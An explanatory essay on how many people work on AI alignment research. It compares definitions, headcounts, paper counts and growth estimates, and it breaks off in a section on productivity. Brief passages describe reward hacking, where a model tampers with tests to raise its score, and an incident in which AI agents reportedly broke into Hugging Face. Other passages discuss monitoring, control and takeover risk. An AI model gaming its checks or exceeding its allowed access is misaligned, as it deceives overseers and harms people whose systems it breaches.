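# The Alignment Research Workforce: Its Size and How It Should Be Organised

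## Alignment research and who counts as doing it

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Developers train a language model by setting it tasks, scoring its answers and adjusting its internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, rather than by writing out its behaviour line by line. Alignment research is needed because high-scoring behaviour is not always good behaviour. A model asked to repair a failing program can raise its score by repairing the program or by tampering with the test that checks it. Researchers call the tampering reward hacking. Punishing it does not reliably help because, as Paul Christiano (2026) explains in *Returning to ARC*, the model may keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty.

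In a chatbot this is mostly a nuisance, and the developer can retrain the model. The field worries more about superintelligence, meaning AI systems far more capable than people, which might hide the fault or stop anyone from correcting it. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account of a research nonprofit in Berkeley, describes the alignment problem as making "current and future" AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's goals and values. Much of the disagreement over who counts as an alignment researcher is about whether work on both current and future systems qualifies.

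Technical AI safety is the wider body of technical work on preventing harm from AI. Besides alignment, it includes interpretability (explaining a network's behaviour from its internals), robustness (keeping behaviour steady on unusual or hostile inputs) and evaluations (testing what a model can do and what it tends to do). It also includes control, which means monitoring and restrictions that limit the damage a model could do even if its goals were bad. Control shows why people distinguish safety from alignment, since even a perfect control scheme would leave a model's bad goals unchanged.

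Governance work deals with people and institutions through laws, standards, company rules and agreements between states. It overlaps with technical work at several points, especially in evaluations, since a regulator and a training team may want the same test. In an earlier talk, given while he was at the AI company OpenAI, Christiano placed alignment inside a broader project of making AI go well, then split alignment into subgoals, from inferring human preferences to verifying the properties of advanced systems.

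### Employers, places and the unit of counting

Four kinds of employer pay for this research. AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind run their own safety teams, which can work on unreleased models. Nonprofits include the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, and METR, which evaluates models. University groups include the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Government institutes are the newest of the four, and the best known are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A few start-ups, such as the interpretability company Goodfire, don't fit well into any of these categories.

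The main hubs of alignment research are London and the San Francisco Bay Area, especially Berkeley and San Francisco. In the 2000s only a handful of people did this work, most of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States or the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The field grew slowly until about 2020 and quickly after that, and published headcounts now put the number of people in the technical field at several hundred at least.

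Those headcounts usually come in full-time equivalents, or FTE. One FTE is one person's full working time, or part-time shares that add up to it. This avoids counting people twice when they work in two places. Christiano, for example, runs ARC and also works one day a week at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so he would appear on both staff lists. In FTE, he counts as a fifth of a person at the Center and at most four fifths at ARC.

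Once the unit is chosen, a count still needs rules for whom to include. Benjamin Hilton (2023) set such rules in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, a count he made for 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives careers advice. He included researchers, engineers and other staff who seemed to work directly on technical safety or on governance. He left out people still training for a role, and machine learning engineers whose systems might serve safety research without having that as their main purpose. He counted only time spent on risks that could be existential, meaning a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future. He treated wider work on AI safety and ethics as indirect and excluded it, even where it seemed relevant.

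Hilton acknowledged that these were judgement calls. His standard was whether one could truthfully give the number "across a distribution of plausible definitions", so his margin of error includes doubt about the definition as well as the data. That is a sensible way to get one figure, but it can hide disagreement about the definition. Two readers who each hold a firm definition might both find the wide margin reasonable while believing in numbers from opposite ends of it.

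### "Almost nobody"

Those readers can be far apart, as *PSA* showed when Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett (2026) published it on 12 June 2026 on LessWrong, a forum where much of the field argues in public. They originally claimed in the title that almost nobody was working on alignment. They later called this wording unnecessarily provocative and changed it to say that almost nobody was *directly* working on *superintelligent* alignment. The post was prompted by a conversation with someone who had assumed that a large fraction of the safety community spent its time on that work.

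Their list of the people who do is short. It includes ARC and "probably" Resolution, a nonprofit that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the theory group Timaeus had just launched under the name Sequent, as Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461*. It also includes the parts of Google DeepMind that work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of what it is for any system to have goals and make decisions, and on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can find the better answer. The remaining entries are scattered people at universities or working independently, some of whom "hang around Berkeley", and a final line with two question marks.

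Nguyen and Barnett classed the work of everyone else in the safety community as indirect: capability evaluations, risk assessments, control, policy, demonstrations and the general science of AI. They allowed that research on understanding misalignment perhaps counts in part, and that "production alignment", which means making current products behave well, might help with the harder problem. They did not call any of this work a mistake, and said that neither of them works on alignment. They were not very sure where to draw the line, but argued that very little work is unarguably alignment research.

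The complaint has a history. Leopold Aschenbrenner had made a version of it three years before, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), where he wrote that far fewer people were on the problem than one might think and that even the research under way was not on track. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means a system about as capable as people across the board.)

The most substantial reply under *PSA* put the number of people doing "direct alignment work" at probably a few hundred, which it described as fewer than one might think but far from almost nobody. Paul Christiano probably wrote the reply. Another comment in the thread quotes his 2016 essay on alignment and attributes the passage to the reply's writer, and the reply's views on ARC and incremental research match those he published under his name that August. If he did write it, the objection comes from the founder of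 the first organisation on Nguyen and Barnett's list.

The commenter counts several kinds of work as alignment research: supervising models whose work people can't easily check, studying how training for honesty generalises, mechanistic interpretability (trying to reverse-engineer a network's computations) and red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour). The commenter grants that most investment has gone into incremental improvements and little into methods that would hold at any level of capability, but says it would be "a definitional stretch" to claim that incremental work isn't alignment work. The commenter also accepts a distinction between detecting misalignment and making systems more aligned, but still counts detection as part of the field. If asked for the best way to work on alignment, the commenter might suggest building "model organisms", small models that researchers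 deliberately misalign to study misalignment.

Other commenters argued that the list was inconsistent. One asked why ARC's speculative interpretability counts when work that builds on current interpretability does not, and suspected that any contact with a frontier model had become disqualifying. Another pointed out that debate is a technique for producing training rewards and that nobody expects it to work at every level of capability, so if the list includes debate, there is no obvious reason to exclude other work on current models. These are good objections to the list, but they weaken the claim behind it less, since removing debate would only make the list shorter.

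### Do lessons from current models carry over?

The argument over what counts as alignment research reflects a factual disagreement about whether what researchers learn from today's models will still hold for far more capable ones. If it does, a few hundred people are working on aligning superintelligence; otherwise, Nguyen and Barnett's short list is about right.

One commenter under *PSA* set out the case against expecting alignment work on current systems to carry over to superintelligent ones, without fully endorsing it. The argument is that aligning a superintelligent system is very different from aligning a current one and, worse, that anyone trying to fix current systems will drift towards methods that depend on the model being weak, because those methods succeed most easily. Human rating, for example, works as long as raters can tell a good answer from a bad one, but the ratings don't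 show when they no longer can. Thane Ruthenis had defended a similar position in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* (2023). He argued that the encouraging experiments on current systems and the pessimistic theory about later ones are much more compatible than they look, because they are about different systems.

Researchers who disagree about how well current models behave can still share a worry about future ones. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thinks that most current language models are pretty well aligned, but his 2025 essay is titled *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) takes the opposite view of current models and expresses equal worry about the future. It attributes the misbehaviour mainly to poor training incentives on tasks that are hard to check, says that remedies such as training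 a model's character have not overcome it in practice, and treats it as a sign of serious problems later. That last step assumes that at least the problems in current models will carry over to later ones.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects future alignment failures to resemble current ones, but he is less confident that current methods will keep working. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he sees no conceptual difference between a model that attempts such a break-in for reward and one that attempts to take over a government. He gives a 20–30% chance that existing methods for alignment and control break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, where "break down" means that nobody can use them to get competitive work out of a system without the system taking over.

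His reason is that the methods would tend to fail together. He sorts the large majority of current alignment research into three groups. Some researchers study and shape how training generalises, and all their approaches fail if very capable models game their training however developers set it up. Some build monitoring and control, which stops working once people can't recognise malicious behaviour even when someone points it out. The rest detect misalignment, which is valuable but doesn't fix the problem by itself. So a few hundred people may provide fewer separate chances of success than you'd expect from their number.

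The same estimate implies that existing methods could in principle extend to superhuman AI in 70–80% of cases. Christiano thinks it fairly likely that we live in one of those cases and that a takeover happens anyway because developers apply the methods badly. He calls this one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC. He also now thinks that building scientific understanding should make up the large majority of alignment work. Someone who accepts his numbers can hardly deny that people improving existing methods are working on the problem.

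A commenter under the same essay disputed them, answering that no current alignment technique has a real chance of scaling further, and that most of what is called alignment research is building training environments "vaguely associated with good behavior". Christiano replied that he does count such adjustments as existing techniques, and that he is more optimistic than the commenter that they will help. The two mostly agree about what people in the field do, but disagree about how useful it will be.

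Two further considerations narrow the gap. First, a commenter under *PSA* distinguished methods that would work for AI of any capability from methods that need only work on the earliest superintelligent systems, which could then help to align their successors. The narrower goal may be much easier, and more present work bears on it because it is closer to present models. Second, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues for first automating the alignment research that people can check by experiment or formal proof, then using the results to safely automate the remaining conceptual research. On that plan, work on today's models matters even if none of its methods survive, provided it yields AI researchers that people can trust.

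The commenters also argued from history. One held that nearly every science since the eighteenth century grew by trial and error with a narrow understanding, and that theory mostly came later. Another answered with general relativity, which Einstein built from principles between 1907 and 1915, a century before anyone detected the gravitational waves it predicts. The atomic bomb is more instructive because both sides could cite it. Physicists could not calculate from first principles how many further fissions each fission would set off in a real pile of uranium, so they had to measure it. But they knew before any pile went critical that the reaction would grow exponentially if that number exceeded one. Alignment researchers have many measurements but have not agreed on a comparable number. One commenter also objected that trial and error on a superintelligent system requires building the dangerous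 system first.

No experiment can settle the question yet. The limited evidence suggests that the form of the problem carries over, but not whether the remedies do. The strictest definition assumes an answer to this open question, which is a reason to be wary of using it to count people.

### Three definitions and five hard cases

Three definitions are in play in these arguments, though the people arguing seldom state them.

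- **Narrow:** research aimed directly at aligning superintelligent systems, by methods that don't rely on the system being weak.
- **Middle:** research on making AI systems, present or future, reliably pursue intended goals, including research on how and why they fail to.
- **Broad:** all technical work that helps to prevent harm from AI, whatever its author calls it. This is technical AI safety under another name.

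Five people who are hard to place show how much depends on the choice.

| Person | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer who trains a product model to be honest | No | Yes, where the work is research | Yes |
| Interpretability researcher | Only the most ambitious work | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator | No | For tests of misalignment | Yes |
| Robustness professor who never says "safety" | No | Often | Yes |
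| Trainee on a three-month fellowship | Depends on the project | Depends on the project | Yes, if trainees count |

Commenters under *PSA* disagreed most sharply about whether engineers who work on production models count. One insisted that people who make these models more honest learn a good deal about supervising systems that are hard to check, though they don't publish it. Another replied that choosing which instruction to add to a model's system prompt has little to do with superintelligence. Both can be right, because the same job title covers both activities. An engineer who finds out why honesty training on one kind of question spreads to another is doing research by any ordinary standard, while one who rewords the prompt until complaints stop is doing product work. People outside the company can't easily tell which kind of work an engineer does.

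The narrow definition of alignment research covers only some interpretability work. Christiano considers ambitious mechanistic interpretability, especially the kind strong enough to train a model against, closely related to ARC's own programme. He classes more modest interpretability as shaping generalisation or detecting misalignment. Two colleagues on the same team, using much the same tools, may therefore fall on different sides of the definition depending on how ambitious their goals are.

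An evaluator may spend half their time measuring whether a model can carry out a cyberattack and the other half measuring whether it lies when it appears to be unmonitored. Only the second task is about the model's goals. The first helps governments and companies judge how much would be at stake if those goals were bad, which is safety work and often governance work too. Counting in full-time equivalents (FTE) allows for this split, since the evaluator can count as half an alignment researcher.

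Trainees are hard to count more because of how long they work than because of what they work on. Hilton's rule excludes people who are still building skills, but trainees on a fellowship, a selective programme of mentored research, may be producing real results. Someone who works full-time for three months contributes a quarter of an FTE over a year. A headcount taken during those months would count that person as one, while Hilton's rule might count them as zero.

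Suppose the professor studies why image classifiers fail on slightly altered pictures and has never written about existential risk. Hilton's rules exclude her work as indirect. David Krueger, himself an academic machine learning researcher, objected to this kind of exclusion in a comment on Hilton's estimate. He thought that emphasising how few people work "directly" on existential risk was likely to backfire. He argued that it encourages an us-against-them mindset and leaves out researchers whose work is technically indistinguishable from work that counts. In his view, it also obscures the fact that the people counted don't know which work reduces the risk most, and that any agreement among them may partly reflect their being a closed community. He added that it gives newcomers the message that they don't count, at a time when concern about AI is growing among researchers on its own.

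Some of this is about tact, and a count can be correct even if it offends people. The point about indistinguishable work, however, concerns the measurement itself. If the professor and a researcher at a safety nonprofit could have written the same paper, a rule that counts only the researcher is measuring motive. That has some value, because motive helps predict what a person will work on next and whether they will change direction when the problem changes. But the result is then a count of committed people, and it will understate the amount of relevant research.

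Krueger's own proposal was to work out more clearly which kinds of work make a particular difference to existential safety, seek agreement on that well beyond the existing community, and encourage more explicit focus on it. A count built that way would assess each project separately. The professor's work on classifiers would count only if its findings help with more capable systems, and the commenters under *PSA* could not agree on whether that was true even for language models.

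## How many alignment researchers there are

Nobody seems to have made the project-by-project count that Krueger wanted. People who publish estimates usually start from a list of organisations, estimate how many staff at each one work on safety, and add them up. They mostly want to know how neglected the field is, since an extra researcher probably contributes more when there are few others. A rough estimate is good enough for that, and Hilton spent only about two days on his.

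### Counts from 2022 and 2023

Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) was the first careful count. The earlier figures he collected ranged from about 50 people working full-time on technical safety in 2020 to between 100 and 200 in 2022. He used "AI safety" and "alignment" interchangeably to mean work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI. He included research scientists, engineers and analysts, and counted in full-time equivalents. Where an organisation published a list of its researchers, he used that. Otherwise he asked people who worked there, counted the people who wrote its safety papers, or fell back on LinkedIn's figures.

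He estimated that there were 277 technical researchers (range 99 to 558) and 86 non-technical ones (range 41 to 203). The familiar figures of 300 and 100 are rounded from these estimates.

McAleese gave every organisation a lower and an upper bound and added up each column, so the true number could only be 99 if every organisation were at its lower bound. If his errors were unrelated, many would cancel and the range would be much narrower. But some errors are shared. A reader who thinks he counted too much as safety work would lower his figures for nearly every organisation, and for that reader the wide range is about right.

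The largest row in the technical table was "Other", with 80 people, more than a quarter of the total. McAleese had first counted authors on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical posts, until a commenter pointed out that many of them worked at organisations he had already listed. He then went through about six months of authors by hand and kept those who didn't, including independent researchers, students and people on fellowships. Commenters also persuaded him to lower his governance estimates. He first put the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge at 10 people, with an upper bound of 70, and ended at 4, with an upper bound of 10.

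Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours followed in January 2023. He put the number working directly on existential risk from AI at 400, with a 90% interval of 200 to 1,000, and thought about three quarters of them were technical. He had combined three estimates:

| Basis of the estimate | Technical | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field | 196 | 151 |
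| An earlier estimate by Gavin Leech, which includes a share of academic computer science | 580 | 100 |
| McAleese's 2022 list, slightly re-sorted | 267 | 81 |

Hilton took the geometric mean, which for three numbers is the cube root of their product. A single high figure raises it less than it would raise an ordinary average. The result is about 312 people for technical work and 107 for governance, or roughly 400 in all.

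The technical column is more informative than the final figure. Leech's method gives three times as many people as the database, mainly because it is meant to include academics who work on relevant problems without belonging to a safety organisation. Leech's interval ran from 125 to 1,848. The three estimates aren't independent, since one of them is McAleese's. Hilton estimated that about 800 more people worked in supporting roles, but his interval for those ran from 2 to 2,357.

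In March 2023, Aschenbrenner compared 300 alignment researchers with 100,000 machine learning researchers. This is probably the most quotable of these figures and the least useful. He took the 300 from McAleese and called it generous. The 100,000 was a guess based on a single machine learning conference that 30,000 people attended in 2021. The ratio therefore compares people who work on existential risk with everyone who does machine learning, including people who use it to predict crop yields. McAleese had already objected to the same 100,000 when Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, used it in 2022. McAleese would count only people who pushed the state of the art forward as capabilities researchers, and thought there were far fewer of them. Aschenbrenner's essay also made a fairer comparison, between about 7 people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team and the company's roughly 400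 employees, although it leaves out OpenAI's other safety staff.

All of these figures describe the field around the time ChatGPT came out. People still repeat them, but they are no guide to the field's current size.

### The count of September 2025

McAleese repeated the count in September 2025. He listed 70 technical organisations with 645 FTEs, of which 620 were at organisations still operating, and 45 non-technical organisations with 489 FTEs. He rounded these to 600 technical and 500 non-technical, or 1,100 people in all. A copy of his post on another forum lists 604 active technical FTEs instead of 620.

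He found the organisations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and then visited their websites himself. He estimated staff numbers from team pages, LinkedIn and recent publications, and described the final figure for each organisation as an intuitive guess. He gave no lower and upper bounds this time, though they would have been useful because readers found mistakes in both directions.

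Apart Research, a group that runs research sprints, appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 people and once with 40. McAleese agreed that this was a mistake. The total falls to 610 without the smaller entry, or 580 without the larger one. The table also includes 48 FTEs at MATS, Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI, which mainly train researchers or give them somewhere to work. Some of their staff manage research, but a strict count of researchers would exclude many of the 48.

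A researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI wrote that the table's figure of 10 FTEs for the group was a major undercount and that about 18 would be right. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, where the table had 30. Differences between the 2022 and 2025 counts also suggest that the estimates are rough. McAleese had put the Center for Human-Compatible AI at 25 people in 2022, and the figure for OpenAI fell from 20 in 2022 to 15 in 2025, even though the company grew enormously in that time. Some of that fall may be real, since OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in 2024.

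Missing organisations matter more than errors in the ones McAleese listed. The same researcher from the Center for Human-Compatible AI noted that many Chinese groups were absent, including some that call themselves safety groups. The technical table includes only one Chinese group, a team of 10 at Peking University. The researcher also said that some academics work more or less entirely on safety without using the label or joining a safety organisation, and proposed renaming the result "the number of people working at AI safety organizations". McAleese agreed that this was what he had measured. He had also removed the "Other" row, except for a couple of individuals he listed by name, so most independent researchers dropped out of the count between 2022 and 2025.

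The non-technical total probably includes some overcounts. A staff member at the Leverhulme Centre, which was back up to 25 FTEs, said that perhaps a quarter of its work, or about 6 FTEs, bore on the risks of transformative AI, and suspected that the Ada Lovelace Institute and other broad institutes were overcounted too. On the other hand, the table lists 10 governance staff each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for Anthropic.

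One reader tried to estimate the size of the undercount from McAleese's revisions. In his 2022 post, McAleese estimated that there were fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, but in his 2025 post he raised that estimate to more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese keeps discovering people who had been in the field for years, he is probably missing a lot of people now, and the true number might be 50–100% higher. That would mean 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs in 2025.

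Only part of the revision supports this argument. McAleese replied that he had found more organisations, but had also changed how he estimated the numbers for past years. In 2022 he assumed that each organisation had grown steadily from its founding. In 2025 he gave each one its current size in every year of its existence, so his data lists 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010. This change raises the estimates for past years even if the earlier count missed no one.

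### Inside the AI companies

McAleese estimated that the leading companies had 85 people, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. He said he had looked for teams working full-time on technical safety or interpretability, and had judged their size from published research agendas and papers. He acknowledged that many more staff might work on safety some of the time.

A Bloomberg column carried by Mint in March 2026 gave a much higher figure. The columnist asked the companies how many people they employed on safety. They declined to say, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to work it out from LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full-time on making AI safe and trustworthy at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, or about one in thirty of their more than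 11,000 employees. It put 119 of them at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimates were too low, and again declined to supply their own. Anthropic told the columnist that all its key teams worked partly on safety, and that well over 119 of its staff spent their working days making advanced AI less risky. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said an extensive team contributed across the company. xAI didn't reply. The companies have an obvious interest in a high number, but their objection has some merit. If a thousand engineers each spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add 100 FTEs, but a search of job titles would miss nearly all of these engineers.

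Putting Glass.ai's number in place of McAleese's moves the technical total from 620 to 908 (620 − 85 + 373). No other correction that readers proposed comes close:

| Change to McAleese's 2025 count | Active technical FTEs |
|---|---|
| None | 620 |
| Remove the larger entry for Apart Research | 580 |
| Remove the smaller entry for Apart Research | 610 |
| Leave out the three training and office organisations | 572 |
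| Center for Human-Compatible AI at 18 | 628 |
| Google DeepMind at 40 | 630 |
| Anthropic at Glass.ai's 119 | 699 |
| All the leading companies at Glass.ai's 373 | 908 |

But 908 isn't a corrected version of 620, because Glass.ai defined the work more broadly. It counted people who keep AI systems secure and people who try to stop chatbots from sending users into psychosis, as well as people who work on alignment, so its 373 could include people who wouldn't belong in McAleese's 85. Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people in bug bounty programmes, who are usually outsiders paid for each flaw they report. And it covered xAI, which McAleese left out.

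If half of the 373 did research that McAleese would have counted, his total would be about 720. Nobody outside the companies can say whether half is right, so these estimates would improve most if the companies published headcounts by team. Small nonprofits are already easy to count because most of them list all their staff on a web page.

### Looser figures from 2026

No later count broken down by organisation seems to have appeared by December 2026. Todd told a reader of his newsletter that 80,000 Hours had commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions), but that they were still unpublished. From his own knowledge of the organisations, he was fairly confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment.

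80,000 Hours' careers guide, *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), puts the number of people working full-time on reducing risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. The 2025 figure is close to McAleese's total of 1,100. 80,000 Hours' introduction to AI risk, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, estimates that only a few thousand people focus on the most important challenges from AI. The two figures can both be right, because these challenges include the misuse of AI and extreme concentrations of power as well as misalignment, and the people who work on them include lawyers and campaigners.

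Figures in the careers guide can also be used as an independent check on McAleese's total of 1,100, and they show that it is too low. BlueDot Impact, a small organisation that has run introductory courses since 2021, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. If McAleese's total were complete, BlueDot's former students would make up almost the whole field, which can't be right because the field includes people who joined long before the courses existed. If half the people in the field had taken a BlueDot course, the field would have about 2,000 people, and if a third had, about 3,000.

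The gap is large enough to suggest that lists of organisations miss a good part of the field, even allowing for differences between the two counts. BlueDot may well use "AI safety" more loosely than McAleese did, some of its students' jobs will be in journalism or event organising, and some students will have found their jobs after September 2025. The lists also largely miss trainees. Organisers expect about 2,000 people to go through research fellowships in 2026, which at three months each would add about 500 FTEs.

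### Counting papers

Counting papers avoids the problem of finding organisations, because conferences publish complete lists of what they accept. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used those lists to study how far safety research deals with harm to Black communities, and in the process counted safety papers. They took 69,290 papers from the main programmes of ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, held between 2020 and 2025, and had language models classify each one by its title and abstract. A first pass kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics, and a second kept only those where that concern was at least as important as any other aim.

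By one count, the number of accepted safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4% over the same period.

Silva and Oduro's definition covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but not general work on reliability. They compared their labels with those of Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences using a broader definition that included robustness. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro had placed only 27% in the same class.

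The second pass also produced the least reliable label in the study. When a different language model repeated it on a sample, the two models made the same decision about whether to keep a paper 85% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. One of the two researchers then read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label for 29. Errors on that scale could change the 2025 total by a few hundred, but they couldn't produce a 38-fold rise.

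The number of safety papers has roughly doubled every year, growing much faster than any estimate of staff. This is partly because the conferences grew, from 6,946 accepted papers to 20,160. If safety's share of accepted papers had stayed at its 2020 level, the number of safety papers would still have risen from 34 to about 100.

Researchers have also changed where they publish. In 2020 much of the field's work appeared as forum posts, preprints and company reports, none of which Silva and Oduro counted. A group that now sends the same kind of work to a conference raises their count even if it has hired no one.

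The largest part of the rise probably comes from people who have never worked at a safety organisation. Once chatbots became widespread, attacking and defending them became an ordinary topic for machine learning groups. Work on attacks, defences, safeguards and removing unwanted capabilities grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 to 60% in 2025. As a rough estimate, if each of the 1,282 papers in 2025 had four authors, there were about 5,100 author places. McAleese's 620 people would have filled 1,860 of them if each had been an author on three papers. The remaining 3,200 or so would have been filled by other people, most of whom presumably spend most of their time on something else.

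Counting papers doesn't show how many researchers there are. A doctoral student who writes one paper on jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and then returns to computer vision adds as much to the paper count as someone who spent the whole year on scalable oversight. AI tools that speed up coding and writing may also have raised the number of papers per person by 2025.

Agent foundations, the most theoretical area, hardly grew between 2020 and 2025. Its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, which works out to about 6 papers in 2020 and 8 in 2025.

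### How fast the field is growing

McAleese fitted an exponential curve to his 2025 data and found that technical staff had grown by 21% a year since 2010. At that rate the field doubles in about 3.6 years (the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of 1.21). Other pairs of figures give quite different answers:

| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, McAleese's 2025 model | 2010–2025 | 21% | 3.6 years |
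| Technical staff, McAleese's 2022 model | 2000–2022 | 28% | 2.8 years |
| Technical staff, from his 2022 count (277) to his 2025 count (620) | 2022–2025 | 31% | 2.6 years |
| Everyone in the field, from 80,000 Hours' round numbers | 2017–2025 | about 54% | 1.6 years |
| Safety papers at ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 107% | just under 1 year |
| All papers at the same conferences | 2020–2025 | 24% | 3.3 years |

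The 21% growth figure is almost certainly too low. McAleese later assumed that every organisation had its present size from the start, which overstates past numbers and understates growth since then. He agreed with a reader who had been in the field in 2015 that his figure of about 50 people for that year was too high. The reader guessed there were at most 30. Going from 30 people in 2015 to 620 in 2025 would require growth of 35% a year.

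The faster rates instead overstate growth, because later lists tend to include more of the groups that already existed. The Stanford Center for AI Safety, founded in 2018, adds 20 people to the 2025 count but isn't in the 2022 one. The same is true of the group around EleutherAI and several university teams, so better searching looks like growth between the two counts. The 54% rate from 80,000 Hours is even less reliable, because "a few dozen" could mean 25 people or 50, and the 2017 count probably didn't use the standards of 2025.

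McAleese's forecasts have a mixed record. His 2022 model predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, which was 22% below the 620 he counted that year. That's respectable for a three-year forecast, and some of the shortfall comes from organisations that the first count missed. His forecast for the number of technical organisations was much worse. In 2022 he expected it to double from 20 to 40 by about 2029, but by 2025 he listed 68 active ones. Either people have been founding small groups much faster than he expected or the first list was very incomplete, and probably both. About two fifths of the staff in the 2025 count work at organisations founded in 2023 or later.

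The best estimate from this evidence seems to be that the number of technical staff is growing by 25–35% a year. That is fast compared with most sciences, but 80,000 Hours judges that the AI industry is growing faster, in both money and people, so safety staff may be a shrinking share of the AI workforce.

### A range for each definition

People disagree about what alignment research is, so there is a separate range below for each of the three definitions. The ranges are for the end of 2026, in FTEs. They are judgements based on the counts above, and the arithmetic is simple enough to redo with other assumptions.

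| Definition | Range |
|---|---|
| Narrow: aligning superintelligent systems directly | 20–160 |
| Middle: making AI systems pursue intended goals, and studying why they fail to | 300–900 |
| Broad: all technical work that helps to prevent harm from AI | 800–4,000 |

For the narrow definition, McAleese's 2025 table lists only 12 FTEs at groups that work wholly on alignment theory or agent foundations, 4 of them at ARC. The list in *PSA* adds the nonprofit launched as Sequent, parts of Google DeepMind and some scattered individuals, which probably brings the number to at least 20. The top of the range is a guess, made in a forum discussion, that about 80 people were working on ways to make AI systems of any ability follow their users and another 80 on aligning AI with values that don't depend on a particular user. That is thin evidence, but the number of agent foundations papers has barely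 grown, which also suggests that there are few researchers.

The estimate for the middle definition starts from 620 and leaves out the smaller Apart Research entry, the three training and office organisations, and the groups that McAleese classed under security, forecasting or control. It also leaves out half the staff of the three largest evaluators, on the assumption that half their work is testing capabilities. That leaves about 475 people, and growth of 21% a year since September 2025 would bring the total to about 600. The companies are again the main uncertainty. Adding half of the extra people Glass.ai found gives about 750, and adding all of them gives about 900. The bottom of the range is the "few hundred" doing direct alignment work, a figure from the reply under *PSA*. The person who gave it knows the field well and was probably applying a stricter standard to each project.

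On the broad definition, McAleese's figure of 620 would grow to roughly 800 by the end of 2026 with no other adjustments, but it leaves out most academics who don't use the word "safety". Only Hilton's estimate, adapted from Leech, was meant to include them, and it has a mean of 580 and an upper bound of 1,848. Four years of 21% annual growth would raise those to about 1,200 and 4,000. The true figure is probably nearer 1,200, but the BlueDot numbers and Todd's "thousands" make it hard to rule out 2,000 or 3,000. Governance staff would add perhaps 400 to 600 people, based on McAleese's 489 with the broad institutes trimmed and a year of hiring added.

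## What a headcount says about research output

A full-time equivalent measures working time, so a field of 600 people could produce a great deal of alignment research or very little. Its output depends partly on how much those people vary in productivity, how often they duplicate one another's work and, now, how much of the research AI systems do for them.

### Unequal productivity

Under Price's law, which the historian of science Derek de Solla Price proposed in the 1960s, half the papers in a field come from the square root of the number of its authors. In a field of 600 researchers, about 24 people would write half the papers. On average, they would each write 24 times as many papers as each of the other 576. A commenter under McAleese's 2022 count applied the law to a field of 400, got 20 people, and expected it to hold for the quality of research as well as the quantity.

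In most scientific disciplines a small minority of authors writes a large share of the papers, but the square-root group's share varies a lot and is often less than half. Lotka's law, which is older than the square-root rule, usually fits the data better. Under this law, the number of authors with X papers is proportional to 1/Xⁿ, where n is usually close to 2. If n is exactly 2, then for every 100 authors with one paper there are 25 with two and about 11 with three.

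McAleese fitted Lotka's law to six months of posts on the Alignment Forum and got an exponent of n = 2.3, with about 80 people who had posted once. Those numbers imply about 114 authors in all. Price's law predicts that the square root of that number, about 11 people, would write half the posts. If nobody wrote more than 24 posts, the top 11 wrote nearly 40% of the total. Adding one person with 40 posts would raise the top group's share to about 46%, so in a field this small, whether Price's law appears to hold can depend on one prolific writer.

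The law's result also depends on where one draws the boundary of the field. If the same 600 researchers belong to six specialities of 100 each, then 10 people in each, or 60 in all, should write half the papers. Since people disagree about what counts as alignment research, "about 24" is best taken as a reminder that output is very unequal.

These figures count papers, and a group that writes half the papers doesn't necessarily make half the progress. The value of research is probably distributed more unequally than the number of papers, because a few ideas change what everyone else works on and most papers don't. Nobody has measured this for alignment. But if Price's law were roughly right, losing 24 particular people would reduce the headcount by 4% and the output by half.

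### Diminishing returns

McAleese pointed out that under Lotka's law, twice as many authors write twice as many papers, as long as the newcomers include the same proportion of prolific people as before. Price's law therefore doesn't imply that a field's total output grows only with the square root of its size, though people sometimes take it to mean that.

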